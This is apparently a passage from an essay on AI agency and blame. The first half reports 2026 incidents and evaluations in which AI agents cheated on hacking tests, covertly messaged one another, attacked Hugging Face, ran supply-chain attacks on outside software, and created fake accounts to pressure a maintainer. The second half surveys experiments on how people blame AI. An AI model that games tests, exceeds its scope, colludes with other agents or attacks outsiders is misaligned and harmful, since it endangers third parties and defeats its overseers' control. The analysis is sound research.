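In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large test of its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to obtain a secret string from a program by exploiting one specified weakness, and was told it would fail if it used any other method. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but some agents, most of which had impossible tasks, found a way to leave each other messages and began to look for ways to cheat.

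*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

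The agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face, even to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret strings, and submitting them would have earned a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the strings. Many agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that scorer, which OpenAI didn't use.

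Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The last column compares each reason with the explanations above.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | A sub-goal of passing |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 | A sub-goal of passing |
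| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | A sub-goal useful for many purposes |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 | Unclear |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 | Following an instruction that no human gave |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 | A sub-goal of passing |
| Helping other agents | 21 | A sub-goal, or a habit or end acquired in training |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong. Still, most of the reasons are sub-goals. Breaking into Hugging Face could help an agent get a pass but not exploit the specified weakness, so the agents were pursuing a different goal from the one in their instructions.

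OpenAI certainly made a mistake in setting impossible tasks, and a defender of premise 1 could say that it had therefore specified the goal badly. But the instructions were clear about which methods counted, and the agents often recognised in their reasoning that what they were doing was out of scope. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A student who steals the answers to an exam understands the exam but cares more about passing than about solving the problems. Training that rewards passes could give an agent a similar priority. That would be a final goal acquired in training, or at least a strong habit, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

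Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. This looks like altruism, though several assumed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the secret string, and so had little to lose. One researcher noted that the agents had collaborated in certain cases during training. They may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

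A few agents held back. One declined to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Both refusing agents represented an option and rejected it, which is what McCarthy meant by "I can, but I won't". But the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did.

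About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the episode may not represent the agents people normally use. But the agents broke into a real company's servers, which makes the episode harder to dismiss as contrived.

### One added sentence

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack outsiders in a similar situation. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 simulated scenarios and ran each five times, as reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In a typical scenario, the agent received a difficult hacking task, a list of systems in scope, and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, but other language models simulated everything the agent could reach.

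Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often an agent tampered with outside software to get at its target. This is called a supply-chain attack, and it can harm anybody who uses that software. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their time limit during an attack, so the rates could have been higher in a longer test.

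Souly and colleagues then took ten scenarios in which Astra had often misbehaved and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. With that sentence, Astra acted against outsiders in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. Most of this behaviour therefore depended on the scope being unclear. The remaining four runs need another explanation, because their instructions ruled the attack out.

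In the same ten scenarios, with the original instructions, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a human. An agent that had overlooked the limit would have had no reason to ask. Getting permission seems to have been another sub-goal, and wording that could be read as approval was enough to meet it. The testers' set-up contributed to this, and a designer could change the automated reply to a refusal.

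Astra may also have recognised that it was in a simulation. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of its behaviour, since attacking imaginary people harms nobody. But in some runs its reasoning included a statement that the software's maintainer was real, and the researchers still consider the behaviour concerning.

OpenAI found almost the opposite in its own test. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results may be correct, because AISI used nearly hopeless hacking tasks and switched off safeguards designed to block such attacks. If Astra had acquired hacking as a final goal, we might expect it to hack during ordinary coding too, if it had the opportunity. But OpenAI acknowledges that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, so its result doesn't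 settle whether Astra has such a goal either.

### Saying that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

AISI designed the Astra test after an incident in July 2026, when agents in its own hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

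The programmer Simon Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards. That explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why they tried. On AISI's and OpenAI's accounts, the attacks were sub-goals. AISI said the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective, according to IT Brief UK, and OpenAI describes Sol's two actions as attempts to find a way into the simulated network.

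Mythos 5 had often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the test. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking the record from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and letting the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

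So a factual mistake can't be the whole explanation. The explicit ban stopped most attacks, which again shows that instructions matter, but information about the victim had no visible effect on the agent's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file.

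Five of the other six models the researchers tested also often attacked in situations where, when questioned, they said attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often recognised that it might be under evaluation. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models.

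This is a problem for anyone who tries to discover an agent's ends by asking it questions, as the tests of consistent preferences do. Mythos 5's answers about harm would give a favourable impression of its priorities, but the belief it expressed didn't control what it did in a long task. On List's account, a belief controls an action only if it makes a difference to that action, and this one apparently made none. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without detailed information about the training.

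### Looking for the source of a goal

Comparing models gives better evidence about training. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate of unprompted cheating in AISI's hacking tests was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour. If cheating were just a useful sub-goal that any sufficiently capable agent discovers, we would expect more capable models to cheat more often. The finding suggests that training also affects how strongly a model pursues a pass, or how readily it breaks rules to get one. AISI adds that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive.

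This complicates premise 1. Humans chose the training techniques, so in one sense they are the source of whatever goals the models acquired. But nobody at these companies decided that an agent should prefer cheating to failing honestly, so humans caused that preference without setting it as a goal.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that rewarded it. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and might show that training had rewarded cheating, but not whether the agent had come to want passes for their own sake or had only learned a habit.

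Transcripts alone can't settle that, because very different agents could produce the same transcript. Imagine three agents that break into a company during a test. One aims at a high score, one tries to do what it thinks the tester wants, and one continues the kind of story in which hackers break into companies. Removing the score should stop the first, a clear objection from the tester should stop the second, and presenting the job as routine office work should stop the third. If an agent continued despite all these changes, it would be more likely that it had acquired a final goal in training. But an agent that recognised the test might change its behaviour for that reason alone, and its written reasoning may be no more reliable than Mythos 5's arguments about the maintainer.

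The sentence that Souly and colleagues added to Astra's instructions worked much like a change to the school penalty in the five-road program, but it changed only what humans had told the agent. To test for a goal that the agent acquired in training, researchers would have to find it inside the model, change it, and see whether the agent acted differently under the same instructions.

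## How people judge an AI that picks the means to a human's goal

People form opinions about AI systems before researchers find out what goals training has given them. Psychologists study these opinions by having people read versions of a short story that differ in who does what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who sets the goal and who picks the means, which are the subjects of premises 1 and 2.

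### Three versions of a bank theft

In every version of the Study 2 story, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The versions differ in what a user, Henry Brown, does beforehand. In the first, he tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into the bank's accounts, so he sets both the goal and the means. In the second, he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI settles on hacking by itself. In the third, he mentions that he wants money for a political campaign but asks for nothing. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence on society, so it hacks the bank.

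Each participant read one version and rated, among other things, how far the AI and Brown had each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved. Participants rated the two on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the scores didn't have to add up to 100.

| Who set the goal | Who picked the means | Blame for AI | Blame for user | Causality of AI | Causality of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
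| User | AI | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI | AI | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

In the second row, the case in dispute, participants blamed the AI 24 points more than the user. When the user had also picked the means, they blamed him 39 points more than the AI. An earlier study with 50 participants used almost the same story as the second version and found a similar gap, with 78.4 for the AI and 45.0 for the user. When participants in that study explained their ratings, about a quarter of the explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, and a fifth mentioned autonomy.

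On average, participants still blamed the AI when a human had set its goal. But the first two versions differ in more than who picked the means. In the first, Brown is a "malicious user" who orders a crime, while in the second he makes an innocent request. The AI may have received more blame in the second partly because nobody else in the story had done anything wrong. A cleaner test would have Brown order a bank theft in both versions and vary only whether he or the AI decided to do it by hacking.

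In the second version, the AI also "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts. Participants therefore read that the AI had made a choice and didn't have to judge this for themselves. A defender of premise 3 would reject that description, and the study can't show how people would have described the same events if the story had used neutral words.

### When the AI also sets the goal

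The AI's average blame rating was 73.7 in the second version and 73.2 in the third. It should have been much higher in the third if people agreed with premise 3, that choosing requires setting one's own goals, and blamed whoever had made the choice. In their appendix, Carro and Lagnado compare the two versions directly and report no significant difference for either the AI or the user on any measure. For causality, the p-values were 0.78 for the AI and 0.64 for the user. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions had the same effect.

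High p-values mean that the study didn't detect a difference, but there may still be one. Estimating roughly from the published averages, spreads and group sizes, having the AI set the goal as well could plausibly have lowered its blame by about 12 points or raised it by about 11. For causality, the range is about 11 points lower to 8 points higher. The blame range excludes another jump like the 26 points between the first and second versions, but not a rise of 10.

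To show that the two versions have practically the same effect, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they would ignore, say 5 points, and find that the plausible range lies within it. Carro and Lagnado report no such test, and their data would fail it. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take about five times as many participants.

The third version is also an imperfect example of an AI setting its own goal. Brown's remark about his campaign triggers the AI's plan, and participants may have thought that the goal came from him or from the developers. They blamed him about as much for mentioning his ambitions as for asking the AI to make money, which supports this suspicion. They may have thought he was hinting, or they may have picked the middle of the scale because they weren't sure.

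### A human who picks the means to an AI's goal

Study 3 swapped the roles. In one version, the AI tells Brown to "generate money quickly", and he decides to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown's blame at 93.9, compared with 73.7 for the AI that had made the same decision in Study 2. Their causality ratings were 92.7 for Brown and 79.5 for the AI. The AI also got less blame than the human for giving the vague instruction, at 25.9 compared with 49.7.

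The difference was larger when the instruction itself was to hack the bank. Participants rated the blame of a human who carried out the AI's instruction at 87.1, and that of an AI that carried out a human's instruction at 47.5. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought a person could refuse an instruction more easily than an AI could. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much control participants thought each had.

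Participants clearly didn't accept the fact that the AI had set Brown's goal as an excuse. They judged him much as most people would judge the courier who drove along the pavement. The AI that made the same decision also had its goal set for it, so the 20-point difference between them needs another explanation. Participants may have thought that the AI was less able to hold back, or that it wasn't conscious.

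Some of the difference may also come from the participants, because Carro and Lagnado recruited separate groups for the two studies. The average age was 37.6 in Study 2 and 44.9 in Study 3, and older people may judge machines differently. A single experiment that randomly assigned people across all the versions would remove this doubt.

### Adding the developer

Study 4 added the company that had developed the AI. In the version where the user sets only the goal, the developer fails to do enough security testing, and Brown goes grocery shopping while the AI works unsupervised. Participants gave the developer 82.2 for blame, the AI 68.5 and Brown 36.4.

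Brown's blame score was 49.7 in the same version without a developer, so it fell by about 13 points when there was one. His causality score fell by a similar amount. The AI's scores fell by only 5 or 6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But the user's drop wasn't significantly larger than the AI's, so the results don't establish that a developer draws blame away from the user and not from the AI. When the user had ordered the hack, his blame stayed at about 87 even with a developer involved.

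Participants gave the AI a high score and the developer a higher one, so these ratings don't support the fear that developers could escape blame by saying "the system decided". But this developer had been careless. In the version where the user orders the hack, it knew from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks and released the system anyway. The study doesn't show how people would judge a developer that had tested its system properly.

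Study 5 divided the AI into a language model, which turned Brown's request into a plan to hack the bank, and a tool that carried out the plan. Participants blamed the tool slightly but significantly more than the language model (79.3 versus 69.9), which suggests that they didn't mainly blame whatever had picked the means. They may have given some weight to which part was closest to the theft. But closeness can't explain the jump between the first two versions in Study 2, because the AI carried out the hack in both.

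### The same decision by an employee, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared a machine with both a person and a company. Their 513 participants in the United States read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot "who can take his own decisions". The versions also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether it made people ill in a dry season or heavy rain prevented any harm.

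Participants cared most about whether Jarvis knew. Whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company made no significant overall difference to how wrong they thought the action was. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Ordinary people can therefore judge how wrong an act is separately from how much to blame the agent, a distinction also found in philosophical theories of blame.

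Participants even blamed the robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented harm, although that difference was only just significant. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is truly responsible. If so, people's ratings of a machine depend partly on their search for somebody else to blame, as well as on the machine's own abilities.

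Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people say that a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech. Participants rated several descriptions of Jarvis, including that he knew the water would be polluted and that he merely had information about it. If "knew" were only a figure of speech for robots, people should have preferred the weaker description more strongly for the robot than for the employee. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind. But people can say that a chess program knows an opening without having a view on whether the program has a mind.

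Other experiments find that people are harder on machines. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human. People expect different things of a machine in a bank theft, a polluted field and a car crash, so no single story can show how people judge AI in general.

### Consciousness, emotion and free will

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, came closer to asking whether a machine chose. He asked 179 people to imagine Sal, a machine that looks, talks and acts just like a human. Sal sees a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop and either steals it or returns it. Some participants read that Sal was conscious, which included feeling pain and emotions and consciously deliberating about what to do. Others read that Sal behaved the same way but wasn't conscious.

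On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the conscious Sal 4.98 on average for acting of its own free will, and the nonconscious Sal 2.97. Whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it made no significant difference. Participants also rated the statement that Sal *decided* to take or return the wallet, and these ratings closely followed those for free will. Someone who denies that today's AI makes choices could cite this as evidence that the ordinary idea of deciding involves consciousness.

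*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* overstates this result when it reports, in its case against List, that people ascribe free will to robots *only* if they presume consciousness. Participants in the nonconscious group had read that Sal did not consciously deliberate, and they may have taken this to mean that it didn't deliberate at all. Their average of 2.97 also shows only mild disagreement, and the answers varied so much that some participants must have agreed that Sal acted freely.

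Another of Shepherd's experiments suggests that some people will say a person decided to do something he wasn't aware of doing. It described a man, Jim, who has no conscious sight on his right side. Another man creeps up on that side, and Jim punches him. Of the 59 participants who accepted that Jim wasn't aware of punching the man, 21 still agreed that Jim had decided to do it. Shepherd thinks these people may have found it hard to exclude consciousness entirely.

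In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall investigated why consciousness matters to people. They described similar humanlike robots to students at Georgia State University and asked about the robots' free will, including whether they could make choices and could have done otherwise. In the second study, an analysis of 278 students' answers, describing the robots as conscious raised the free will ratings, but the effect was barely statistically significant. It had no significant effect on judgements of moral responsibility.

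A statistical analysis suggested that students' beliefs about the robots' emotions accounted for the effect. Students who thought the robots could feel emotions such as guilt and pride tended to credit them with free will. Believing that the robots could experience sounds or smells made no significant difference once the analysis took beliefs about emotions into account. Nahmias and colleagues argue that free will depends on feelings, much as Véliz argues that moral agency does. However, their experiment can't confirm that beliefs about emotions cause the judgement, because they varied the robots' consciousness but only measured beliefs about their emotions. Students who already thought the robots were free may have been more willing to credit them with guilt.

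They also varied whether the robots learned from experience or had all their knowledge programmed in. This made no discernible difference in either study. The students may have assumed, like Samuel, that even a robot that learns is only following its program.

### What ratings can and cannot settle

More recent work on AI autonomy doesn't necessarily measure whether people think an AI makes choices either. The first experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) compared an autonomous AI assistant with one without autonomy. It measured whether people thought the assistant had a mind or was sentient, how they thought people should treat it, and whether they felt threatened and supported bans. Somebody could find an assistant threatening and still think it only follows instructions.

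A direct test would describe what an AI did without using words such as "decided", then ask people whether the AI chose to do it. The test should also include harmless cases, such as an agent that picks a train for its user, because people may describe a theft differently from a booking. Carro and Lagnado used only a harmful scenario and recruited only native English speakers in Britain and the United States.

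Such a test could show that premise 3 does not match the ordinary meaning of "choose". It would show this if competent speakers regularly said that an agent chose the 9:15 train even when they knew that its user had set the destination. A defender of the premise could reply that she means thick choice, but then she could not rely on the ordinary sense of the word to conclude that AI makes no choices.

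Surveys can show how people use a word, but they are much less useful for finding out what happens inside a system. To learn whether an agent compared several trains before it booked one, researchers have to examine the agent. Surveys also cannot settle whether a machine deserves blame, as Stuart and Kneer acknowledge, because most people could be wrong about that.

It isn't clear what participants mean when they give an AI 74 out of 100 for blame. People blame crashes on faulty brakes without thinking the brakes did anything immoral. Carro and Lagnado could have checked for this by including a version in which an ordinary software fault emptied the accounts. If the fault had also scored about 74, we could infer little from the AI's score about whether people regard the AI as a moral agent.

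The ratings may be a better guide to how juries will tend to decide. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about what caused a harm often rest on common sense. But the participants read a few paragraphs and answered alone, while jurors hear evidence about how a system worked, receive instructions on the law and argue with each other before reaching a verdict.
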